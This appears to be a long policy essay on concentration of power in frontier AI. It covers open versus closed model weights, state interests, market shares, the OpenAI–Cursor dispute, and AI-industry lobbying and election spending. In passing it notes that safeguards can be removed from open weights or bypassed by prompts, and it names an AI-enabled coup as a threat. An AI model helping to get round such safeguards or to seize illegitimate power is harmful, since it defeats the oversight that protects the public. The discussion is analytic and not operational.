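# Concentration of power in AI, and whether closed models serve a state's interests

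## Closed models, open weights and what counts as a state's interest

A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier models. Some of these companies release models for anyone to download. Others, including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep their models on computers they control and sell access to them. The companies make that choice, but governments have a stake in it. If a country's companies build the strongest models, is the country better off when those models stay private?

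Whether keeping AI models private serves a state's interests is hard to judge, partly because "private" covers several arrangements and partly because the same arrangement can help a country in one respect and harm it in another.

### Weights, compute and access

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer runs trillions of words and pieces of words through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that it predicts the text better. Anyone with the weights and enough compute (chips, data centres and electricity) can run the model. Training a frontier model takes a lot of compute, and running one takes less but still a considerable amount.

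Most people use a model without handling its weights, either through a website or through software that sends requests to an API, an interface to a model running on someone else's computers. A model is closed when the developer keeps the weights, so that everyone else must use a service the developer controls or licenses. It is open-weight when anyone can download the weights and run them.

*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, is the fullest official account of what changes when a developer publishes a model's weights. Users can retrain a published model on their own data for far less than it costs to build one, and they can remove its safeguards the same way. They can also run it on their own machines, so a hospital or a bank need not send its records to the developer, and the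 developer cannot see what anyone is doing with the model. Publication cannot be undone, because people who already have copies can pass them on even if a hosting site takes the files down. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party can switch off.

### From internal use to full release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from models that never leave the developer to models whose every component is public. The powers that matter to a state vary across these levels roughly as follows.

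| Form of release | Use | Inspect | Modify | Copy | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal only | Developer's staff | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Restricted access | Users the developer selects | Selected users can test outputs; the developer may show some of them more | Developer, and users where it allows | Developer; users can imitate outputs | Developer, user by user |
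| General API | Anyone who accepts the terms | Users can test outputs | Developer, and users within the options it offers | Developer; users can imitate outputs | Developer, for one account or for all |
| Open weights | Anyone with enough compute | Anyone can examine the weights, but usually not the training data | Anyone | Anyone, though a licence may set limits | Nobody |
| Full open source | Anyone with enough compute | Anyone can examine weights, code and data | Anyone, including by retraining from the start | Anyone | Nobody |

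At the closed end, outsiders may not know that a model exists. Solaiman gives less extreme examples. Google announced its image generator Imagen, and DeepMind its language model Gopher, without letting the public use either. A government that wants to know what such a model can do has to rely on the developer's word unless a law or contract gives it access.

Developers have recently begun to restrict access to their strongest systems. In June 2026, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), Anthropic said that 150 more organisations in 15 countries would get Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, before its general release so that they could repair their own systems. Researchers call such arrangements structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the idea as letting the developer enforce policies on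 use, monitor users and revoke their access. An ordinary API gives the developer the same powers over many more users.

Closed models are still not fully secure. Users can write prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Outsiders once worked out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by running standard tests through the API. A rival can also train another model on a closed model's answers, which is called distillation, and acquire some of the same abilities without access to the weights. Limiting downloads of the weights to approved people is even less secure, since any of them can share the file. When Stability AI tried to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the company had opened a hosted version.

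People often say "open source" when they mean open weights. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes the two, noting that Meta published the weights of Llama 2 under a licence that falls short of the standard criteria for open-source software. In the stricter sense, open source also includes the training data and code, as with BLOOM, a multilingual model built by more than 1,000 researchers. The difference matters to anyone who wants to understand why a model behaves as it does or to rebuild it, but less to someone who only wants to run it. A ministry that has the weights of a very large model but no data centre can neither rebuild the model nor run it.

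Publishing a model's weights differs most sharply from other ways of deploying it because it is irreversible. A developer can move from internal use to an API and back, but it cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. Keeping a model closed therefore preserves the developer's other options, a benefit separate from secrecy. The drawback is that customers and foreign governments may build on someone else's model in the meantime. The choice also belongs primarily to the developer rather than the state.

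### Closure and concentration

Arguments about closed models often turn into arguments about monopoly. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that a handful of closed providers would hold too much power and be more likely to shape regulation to suit themselves. That may well be right, but closed models and a small number of providers can each exist without the other.

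Companies with closed models can compete hard with each other. When Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher on one widely used index of model quality, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. None of the four companies had published the weights of these models, but a customer who disliked one company could go to another.

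A firm can publish its weights and still dominate. Developers have made more than 113,000 derivative models from Qwen, the open-weight family of the Chinese company Alibaba, according to American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate*. Meta and Google together have fewer. The count comes from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and measures how often developers adapt a model, not its use or revenue. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, open models had only about a third of usage in late 2025. Still, Alibaba is dominant among people who build on open models. Its dominance differs from OpenAI's because Alibaba can decline to publish the next Qwen but cannot cut anyone off from a version it has already published.

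Closed models encourage concentration of power, because a newcomer who cannot build on existing weights has to pay to train a model from scratch. But forcing every company to publish its weights would not lower the cost of chips, and a state worried about concentration has other tools, such as competition law, that do not require companies to release weights.

### Five interests, and whose they are

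"The national interest" hides at least five separate things in this debate.

The argument for closed models is most direct when the interest is security, meaning the state's ability to prevent and withstand attack. NTIA warned that hostile governments could avoid the cost of training a model by adapting an American open one for military use on machines that no American developer can observe, which would also weaken US limits on chip exports. But the state's own forces can use the same freedom. Dahlgren (2024), in *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, pointed out that the Pentagon could run open models on its own infrastructure without having to certify an outside developer, though he acknowledged that his evidence was preliminary.

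Prosperity includes both the income of companies that sell AI and the savings of those who buy it, and a gain in one can reduce the other. A study cited by American Action Forum found that proprietary models cost six times as much as open ones on average, and estimated that switching to open models could have saved buyers $24.8 billion in 2025. Some of that saving would have come from the revenue of American developers, who say they need it to pay for the next model. The country's net gain would therefore have been less than $24.8 billion.

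Freedom from dependence means being able to carry on when a supplier refuses, fails or raises its price. It matters most to dependent states, countries that rely on frontier models from another jurisdiction, but a government can also depend on its own companies. Dahlgren compared closed models to military hardware that only the manufacturer can service. He noted that when the US Army bought a new assault aircraft, it passed over a bid $3.6 billion lower in favour of a supplier that handed over all the technical data for maintenance.

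Open and closed models offer a state different kinds of influence abroad. NTIA expected that countries building on American open models would have less reason to develop their own or adopt those of America's rivals, and that the United States would find it easier to set international norms. A closed model offers a more coercive kind of influence, the power to grant or refuse access.

The last interest is constitutional order at home, which means that people hold power by lawful means and that courts, legislatures and elections can restrain or remove them. Publishing a model's weights puts dangerous abilities within reach of more people, but keeping the weights closed leaves those abilities under the control of very few. At the extreme, that control could make possible an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power illegitimately by relying on advanced AI where it would once have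 needed many people.

These are interests of the state, meaning the lasting political community and its institutions. The government in office, meaning the people who now hold executive power, can want things that are bad for the state. An administration that could press three companies to deny service to its opponents would benefit from closed models, and its successor would inherit the same power. Developers also have their own interests. An early draft of the US executive order of June 2026 on early government access to powerful models called for a 90-day review. *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* (Gold, 2026) reports that industry sources told CNN many companies wanted a shorter one. The final version asked for a voluntary review of up to 30 days. The companies' preference is not evidence of whether 30 days is enough to find a dangerous flaw.

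The conflict between a state's interests is clearest where American firms use Chinese open models. AT&T has moved some of its workloads from proprietary models to open ones, a few of them Chinese. Open models now handle about a quarter of its AI use, and it expects that share to reach 80 percent. AT&T reports lower costs, more control over its data and a wider choice of suppliers, so the switch serves prosperity and makes the company less dependent on a few American vendors. But it also gives Chinese developers influence over the standards that American software follows, and raises worries about data and sensitive uses. Chinese models can also help with security. When Hugging Face investigated an intrusion into its systems in July 2026, the safeguards in Anthropic's closed models blocked much of the analysis, so the company turned to a model from the Chinese firm Z.ai. The Trump administration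 has considered putting Chinese open-model developers on a trade blacklist, which would make the United States less reliant on China but more reliant on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at higher prices.

CSET found the same pattern using a somewhat different list of priorities. People who agree on the facts about open models reach opposite conclusions because they rank the goals differently, and much of the evidence is too weak to change their minds.

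### From NTIA's advice to the restrictions of 2026

Large companies had been moving towards closed models for some time before governments took much interest. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, to leave time for research on misuse. Solaiman surveyed the years that followed and found that the more powerful language models tended to stay closed, especially those from big firms.

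In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to examine the risks and benefits of published model weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) gathered 332 public comments and reported in July 2024. It assessed marginal risk, the danger a new release would add beyond that from closed models, older technologies such as search engines, and weights already published. It weighed three policies: restricting publication, monitoring the field while building the capacity to act, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring and advised the government not to restrict the wide availability of weights "at this time".

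NTIA found the evidence insufficient to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It did not conclude that open weights were safe, and it expressly kept the option of restricting later classes of model. It also acknowledged that because researchers mostly study models that are already released, proof of a danger might arrive only after the dangerous weights had spread. Its partial remedy was to treat the best closed models as an early warning, since open ones would probably match them within months or years, and to measure that delay. The delay is the same thing as a lead, the time by which one developer or country is ahead of another. The advice also reflects the models of mid-2024, when NTIA could write that no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical or biological weapons than a person could already get from the internet.

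Meta, whose Llama models had made it the leading American advocate of open weights, then changed course. Developers received Llama 4 coolly in April 2025, and a year later Muse Spark became the first Meta model without open weights. Meta had an obvious commercial reason, since it was spending enormous sums and needed a return. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, gave another reason. He said, in remarks quoted in ABP Live's *Meta's New AI Is Inside Facebook, Instagram & WhatsApp*, that the model had "triggered some high-risk areas" early in training, particularly biological risk. This is roughly the sort of evidence NTIA had been waiting for, but it is Meta's judgement of its own product, and Meta had a financial reason to reach it.

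The retreat was not complete. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open while keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, to itself. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) judged Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by some distance. Without it and one other new American release, he wrote, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. Meta now seems to publish models slightly less advanced than its best, so the matter to debate is how large that gap should be.

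Governments moved to restrict AI models in 2026. The 2024 debate had been about published weights, but American export controls on models applied to closed ones. The Biden administration had already controlled the export of certain closed weights in a January 2025 rule, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use two Anthropic models, according to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The American safety review of new models excluded open-weight models, according to a Japanese trade report, クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026). China, whose companies had gained much of their foreign following by publishing weights, proposed in October to require export licences for its most advanced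 models, as The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports. American law on open weights was still unsettled in December, when the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was urging lawmakers to preserve access to them, according to Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

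## Why a few companies control frontier models, and the economic power that gives them

Only a few companies make frontier models, so governments could restrict the models in 2026 by dealing with those companies. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in front, with Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek also in contention. Keeping models closed helps keep the group small, but training costs and the ownership of computing equipment matter more. Closure also affects how much the companies can earn from their position.

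### Training costs favour whoever has the customers

A developer pays to train a model once, and then pays a little more each time somebody uses it. If training costs F, serving one more unit costs c, and the developer sells q units, then

average cost per unit = c + F/q

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model costs $2 billion to train and $1 per unit to serve. A unit is a million tokens, the pieces of words in which developers measure and sell text. The developer's average cost per unit is $3 if it sells one billion units and $1.40 if it sells five billion.

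Suppose the going price is $2 a unit. The larger developer makes 60 cents a unit, or $3 billion in total, after paying for training. That would cover another training run and leave $1 billion. The smaller developer loses $1 billion, although its model is just as good and costs no more to run. If training costs double to $4 billion, the gap in average cost also doubles, from $1.60 to $3.20 a unit.

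Developers also have to pay F again for each new generation. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and scheduled its removal from the API for 11 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). That gave OpenAI about sixteen months of API sales to recover the model's training cost.

By itself, the formula predicts a single winner, since average cost falls as long as sales grow. That hasn't happened so far, because customers want different things from different models, and c rises above a dollar when a company runs out of chips.

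### Chips, money, data, people and the cloud

Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips. Gertz and Kilcrease report that it kept 56% of its revenue as net profit in its 2025 financial year, about five times the average for large American companies. Other designers had about a third of the market by the end of 2025. But one manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, largely in Taiwan. New factories take time to build, so a developer with plenty of money may still have to wait for chips.

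Companies that can order early and in bulk have a large advantage. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, though not all of it is for AI (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*). Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. The research group Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data center operating in September, at about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*). It belongs to SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026.

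Revenue from one model helps to pay for the next, as in the illustration. OpenAI's CFO said its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, passed $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026). Later reports give much larger figures but are poorly sourced. By September 2026 Axios was reporting nearly $70 billion for OpenAI, citing unnamed sources (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). In August, Reuters had reported more than $65 billion for Anthropic, citing one unnamed source (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). If those figures are even roughly right, a newcomer would need investors to match what the leaders can increasingly pay from sales. Revenue isn't profit, though, and the leaders rely on investors too.

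It is harder to tell how much user data matters. A developer with many users can see where its model fails and train on corrections that no outsider has. Google, Meta and X also already have large audiences for whatever they build. But business contracts commonly stop developers from training on customers' data, and business customers already provide most of Anthropic's revenue and a growing share of OpenAI's. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, also weakens the advantage. Musk admitted in court that xAI had used it on OpenAI's models, as Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports.

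Few engineers know how to build a frontier model, and AI companies have offered some of them hundreds of millions of dollars. Meta had plenty of money and chips, but its Llama 4 models disappointed developers in 2025. This suggests that money and chips aren't enough, and perhaps that the engineers are worth what they're offered.

A developer without its own data centres has to rent them, often from a competitor. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have historically held about two-thirds of the world's cloud market. Google is the most integrated, since it designs chips, runs data centres, trains its Gemini models and puts them into its own search and email. Gertz and Kilcrease point out that a company like this could give its own model team cheaper computing than it sells to rival developers. Anthropic trains on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, which is one of its two closest rivals. It also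 reportedly pays SpaceX, another competitor, $1.25 billion a month for data-centre capacity, a figure that Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* takes from TechCrunch. That would be $15 billion a year, nearly a quarter of the revenue Reuters reported for Anthropic.

Investment also ties the companies together. Nvidia holds stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the French developer Mistral, and OpenAI committed to buy Nvidia chips as part of Nvidia's investment in it. Such deals can make demand look stronger than it is, and trouble at one company could spread quickly to the others.

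Competition authorities noticed this fairly early. A 2024 essay from Chatham House, a London research institute, highlighted a report on foundation models that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority published that April. The regulator worried that companies controlling chips or data might shut rivals out, that incumbents might use their existing products to steer customers' choices, and that partnerships might strengthen both kinds of company. It was warning about how the market could develop and did not find that anyone had broken the law.

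### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. You square each company's percentage share of a market and add up the squares. The result runs from near zero, when there are many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. A market split equally between two firms scores 5,000, and one split equally among ten scores 1,000. Under the US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

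Market shares are hard to find because developers guard their usage data and sell through subscriptions, business contracts, cloud partners and APIs. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) measured one small part of the market, the text-model use that passes through OpenRouter. They estimated that in the week of 14 September 2025, Anthropic took in $2.70 million there, Google $831,000, OpenAI $359,000 and xAI $348,000, and that the open models of the ten largest providers took in $142,000 combined.

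These amounts add up to $4.38 million, so Anthropic had about 62 percent, Google 19 percent, and OpenAI and xAI 8 percent each. The squares of these shares are roughly 3,800, 360, 67 and 63. The open models add only a few points, bringing the index to about 4,300.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied downloads of open-weight models from Hugging Face. The ten leading publishers of recent models had shares ranging from 2.2 to 16.4 percent. The table gives the index for that market and three others, calculated from the published shares. The index is a minimum where only the leaders' shares are available.

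| Market measured | Period | Leading shares | Index | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips, by designer | End of 2025 | Nvidia, about two-thirds | At least 4,400 | Gertz and Kilcrease |
| Cloud computing, worldwide | Historical shares, as of a 2026 paper | Google, Amazon and Microsoft, about two-thirds together | Roughly 1,500 or more | Gertz and Kilcrease |
| Text-model revenue through OpenRouter | One week, September 2025 | Anthropic 62%, Google 19% | About 4,300 | Nagle and Yue |
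| Downloads of recent open-weight models, by publisher | August 2024 to August 2025 | LM Studio's community 16.4%, DeepSeek 9.6% | About 500 | Longpre and colleagues |

The OpenRouter result is a poor guide to the whole market for frontier models. OpenAI, whose revenue may be near $70 billion, had only an 8 percent share on OpenRouter, because most of its customers use ChatGPT or go to OpenAI directly. The download figure probably understates developers' influence, since LM Studio's community mostly repackages models that others trained. The chip figure is the firmest evidence of concentration in the table.

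### Where the 80 percent figure comes from

People often say that closed models have 80 percent of usage and 95 percent of revenue. Both numbers come from a study by Nagle and Yue, which was also American Action Forum's source on prices and savings.

Nagle and Yue collected daily token counts and prices for every model on OpenRouter from May to September 2025, and estimated revenue by multiplying each model's tokens by the lowest price on offer. Open models averaged 20.67 percent of tokens and 4.18 percent of revenue. In *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Eastwood gives average prices of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and 23 cents for open ones. Nagle and Yue's sixfold price difference is weighted by usage, and is consistent with the token and revenue shares. For example, if 80 tokens cost six cents each and 20 cost one cent each, the 80 bring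 in 96 percent of the revenue.

Price and measured quality don't explain why customers stayed with closed models. Nagle and Yue matched the models to published test scores and found that open models averaged about 90 percent of the closed models' score on a set of graduate-level science questions. Some customers paid more for a closed model that scored worse than an open one. They may have had good reasons, such as reliability, the cost of switching or distrust of Chinese developers, but the study could not separate these reasons.

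OpenRouter handled just under 1 percent of the market for running language models. Its data exclude chatbot subscriptions and open models that people run on their own machines. Nagle and Yue argue that people who use a service designed for switching between models are probably more willing than most to try open ones, so closed models may do even better elsewhere. That is plausible for ordinary buyers, but less convincing for big companies with their own servers, because OpenRouter's data don't show which open models they run there.

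The 80 percent figure is also out of date for OpenRouter. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, a June 2026 post on Tunguz, a venture investor's blog, put open-weight models at 69.1 percent of the platform's tokens that it could assign to an open or a closed model. Revenue may have shifted much less. If closed models still cost six times as much, their 30.9 percent of tokens would bring in about 73 percent of revenue.

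### What control earns

In Nagle and Yue's data, only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5 on OpenRouter, while 16 companies offered the open model DeepSeek-V3 and competed to serve it more cheaply. The developer of a closed model competes with other models but has almost no competition from other sellers of the same model, so it can charge well above what the model costs to serve.

How far above is uncertain. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that models priced 10 percent lower had only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more usage, and concluded that closed developers keep pricing power for the work that matters most to customers. But the more expensive models are often better, so this comparison doesn't measure how many customers Anthropic would lose if it raised the price of one model by 10 percent.

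Developers can also withdraw a model that customers have built on. When OpenAI announced the end of GPT-5 mini, it gave six months' notice and recommended GPT-6.1 Terra, whose input price was four times that of GPT-5 mini and whose output price was 2.5 times as high. Customers could instead switch to GPT-6 Luna, which cost less than GPT-5 mini. Versions of GPT-5 mini that customers had adapted for their own use were to stop working on the same day as the original. Google's method is less visible. From 1 December 2026, it planned to automatically send requests for two older Gemini models to newer ones with different prices and behaviour, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). A hospital that had tested one of the older models would need to test its replacement.

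High prices make a country richer when foreigners pay them. The United States gains export income when a German bank overpays an American developer, but when an American bank overpays, the extra money only moves from one American company to another.

A developer can also benefit from a model that it doesn't sell. Frontier companies already use their own models to write code for the next ones, so their engineers can have better tools than any customer. Gertz and Kilcrease suggest that Google or Meta could use a private model to target advertising, and that a company whose model was good at picking stocks might make more by trading than by selling access. This is plausible, since DeepSeek began as a side project of a trading firm. Market share figures would not include such profits, and outsiders would know little about what the model could do.

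A frontier developer can also compete with the companies that build products on its model, and it can see from its sales which kinds of product are taking off. OpenAI and Anthropic both supplied models to the coding tool Cursor while selling coding tools of their own. Users may benefit from the extra choice, but Cursor was paying two of its competitors for models it needed, and either could stop supplying it.

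### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to buy Cursor for $60 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted a coding agent to compete with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, among others. The purchase closed on 14 August.

Two weeks later OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI proposed a cutoff on 12 November, which gave the longest notice the contract allowed, and said Cursor would get no new models in the meantime. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms. It pointed out that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

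The complaint had some basis, but OpenAI also stood to gain. IDC (2026), a market research company, judged that the withdrawal would strengthen Codex. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote in a post that his company had trusted OpenAI "to be neutral infrastructure for our business" (quoted in IBTimes Australia, *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*).

The immediate damage looked small. Truell said OpenAI's models served about 5 percent of Cursor's user traffic. Developers could still connect their own OpenAI accounts or use the models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. Anthropic promised more compute for its Claude models in Cursor. IDC suggested Anthropic had its own reason to help, because it relied on SpaceX for compute.

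OpenAI extended Cursor's access on the day of the deadline instead of cutting it off, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Standard, says that Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, would get OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including the advanced Astra. The deal included stronger protections on how SpaceX could use the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the price, and OpenAI didn't explain why it changed its mind. Clubic relays TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public and that SpaceX hoped to win OpenAI as a data-centre customer, but notes that neither is confirmed.

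So the threat did not end in a cutoff, but it may have won OpenAI better terms. Cursor was also unusually well placed to resist, because it had several suppliers, an owner worth more than $2 trillion and data centres that OpenAI might want to rent. Few customers have any of these. When reports in June 2025 suggested that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, another coding tool, Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to Claude. Two months later it revoked OpenAI's own API access, after finding that OpenAI staff had used Claude for internal tests before a major launch. AI Central's *Access Revoked*, which describes both cases, notes that Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing AI systems. The rule has an obvious purpose, but it could affect nearly any software company that might one day want to build its own model.

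### Whether rivalry is enough

None of these companies has held the lead for long recently. From February 2024 through June 2026, the lead on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, changed 17 times, or about once every seven weeks (Epoch AI, 2026). If a developer raised prices sharply or let its model fall behind, its customers would soon have a reason to leave, and some could switch by changing a line of code.

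But the lead can pass back and forth among the same few companies without making it any easier for a new competitor to enter. A change of leader also matters more to some customers than to others. A programmer on OpenRouter can switch to the leading model from week to week. Nagle told Eastwood that many companies have built their tools around one closed model, and that moving would be costly in the short run even if it saved money later. Those companies may put up with a lot before they switch.

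The market could also become more or less concentrated. Gertz and Kilcrease consider two possible futures. In one, a company's models become good enough to improve themselves, so a small lead keeps growing until rivals drop out and the company has a monopoly. In the other, cheap followers copy each advance so quickly that nobody can recover the cost of making it. Cheap open models are already pushing some of the market toward the second future. The 17 changes of leader are evidence that no such monopoly had formed by mid-2026, but they are weaker evidence about whether one could form later.

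A government may not want as much competition as possible. Dangerous abilities are easier to keep from an enemy when only one or two developers have them, and a developer that isn't racing may take more care. Gertz and Kilcrease take this argument seriously, but they think a monopolist would be so important to the economy that the government could hardly regulate it. I find their objection stronger, because the government would need the company's cooperation for the controls that made a monopoly attractive.

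That danger grows with every hospital, bank and ministry that comes to depend on the company.

Several rivals are therefore better for the state than one, and they limit what any single company can charge or refuse. Competition does much less to prevent things that all of them have reason to do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all gain from entering their customers' markets and from keeping their best models to themselves at first. They also depend on many of the same chips, so a shortage would hurt all three. OpenAI remarked in its notice to Cursor that xAI's terms of service were similar to its own, so a customer who objects to one company's conditions may find much the same ones elsewhere. Anthropic could step in for Cursor because it wanted the business. A customer that all the leading closed developers turned away would have to make do with open-weight models, and most of the best of those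 are Chinese.

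## How control of models can become political power

Owners of frontier AI companies can spend their profits on politics, as oil and drug companies have for decades. Controlling a model gives them some further influence. The developer of a popular chatbot decides how it answers political questions, and officials who want to regulate a closed model often have to ask its developer what the model can do.

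Politicians still need votes, though, and rulers still need people to carry out their orders. Some researchers fear that much more capable AI could replace those people, so that a small group could take over a country with hardly anyone's help.

### Lobbying, expertise and information

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million lobbying the US federal government from July to September 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an investigation by the Washington watchdog group POGO. The companies' own filings add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to different accounting methods, so the $7.5 million total is approximate. Meta spent another $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company, according to Gold's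 *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

These are small sums for such companies. Anthropic reported spending $2.11 million on lobbying for the quarter. If its annualised revenue was about $65 billion, as Reuters reported in August, it spent roughly $1 of every $8,000 in revenue on lobbying.

OpenAI's lobbyists discussed cybersecurity tests, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Developers may need that protection to warn each other about a dangerous flaw. But it could also help them cooperate against their customers' interests, which would weaken the rivalry that now limits their power. Anthropic's lobbying topics included child safety, export controls, and a bill to make data-centre companies pay electricity costs that now fall on households.

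Lobbyists also bring knowledge that officials lack. In September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, promised at the White House to regulate themselves through internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", which is weaker than legally binding. The government can still demand answers, as the Federal Trade Commission did when it sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and privacy. But investigators need to know enough about the models to ask for the right documents and understand them.

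Influence over what the public reads is harder to measure. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said somebody had changed the bot's instructions without authorisation. Users noticed because the answers were so odd, but they would probably have missed a subtler change, such as Grok describing one party's tax plan a little more favourably.

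### Money in the 2026 elections

Most of the AI money in the 2026 congressional elections went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces two rival networks. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors in the company. It favors light federal regulation. Public First, which wants stricter rules, formed a few months later to oppose it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million.

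Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, part of the second network, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the use of its gifts in elections. The gifts may still have freed other donors' money for campaigns.

The networks' largest fight was over Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, who ran in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Bores lost despite having more money behind him, so the result is poor evidence that money decided the race. But a legislator in another state might well see the $8 million spent against him and decide not to sponsor an AI bill,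 an effect that win rates don't measure.

The advertisements often did not make clear what the donors wanted. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes two that used phrases unrelated to AI. One praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, for having "fought back against MAGA", and the other called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior".

The table compares the networks with Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI. He was the election's largest donor, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026), though he gave to help Republicans generally and not only to influence AI policy.

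| Network or donor | Amount | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | More than $63 million spent, by its own count | 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won | NDTV Profit |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million spent | 41 of its 48 congressional candidates won, with two races still uncalled | NDTV Profit |
| Elon Musk | $486 million donated | 2 of the 40 candidates he backed with at least $100,000 won | Hindustan Times |

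Leading the Future's win rate is high mainly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. But in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) found that the side backed by crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election. Those groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing sides, though about $64 million of that was crypto money in a single Ohio race, so the total reflects crypto spending more than AI spending.

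The losses also don't prove that voters ignored the money, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that in California, billionaires including Google's co-founder Sergey Brin outspent supporters of a tax on their wealth by 250 to one, and that on election night the tax looked likely to fail.

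The money clearly gave very few people a large role in the argument. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, investors in AI companies, gave $116 million, and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million. That is $166 million from four people, mostly for Republicans. By contrast, White found that the Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI rules, spent $612,000 in a North Carolina race. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) warns that such giving drowns out everyone else. The center campaigns against unlimited election spending, but its concern applies to both networks. They disagree about regulation, but both rely largely on people who profit from AI.

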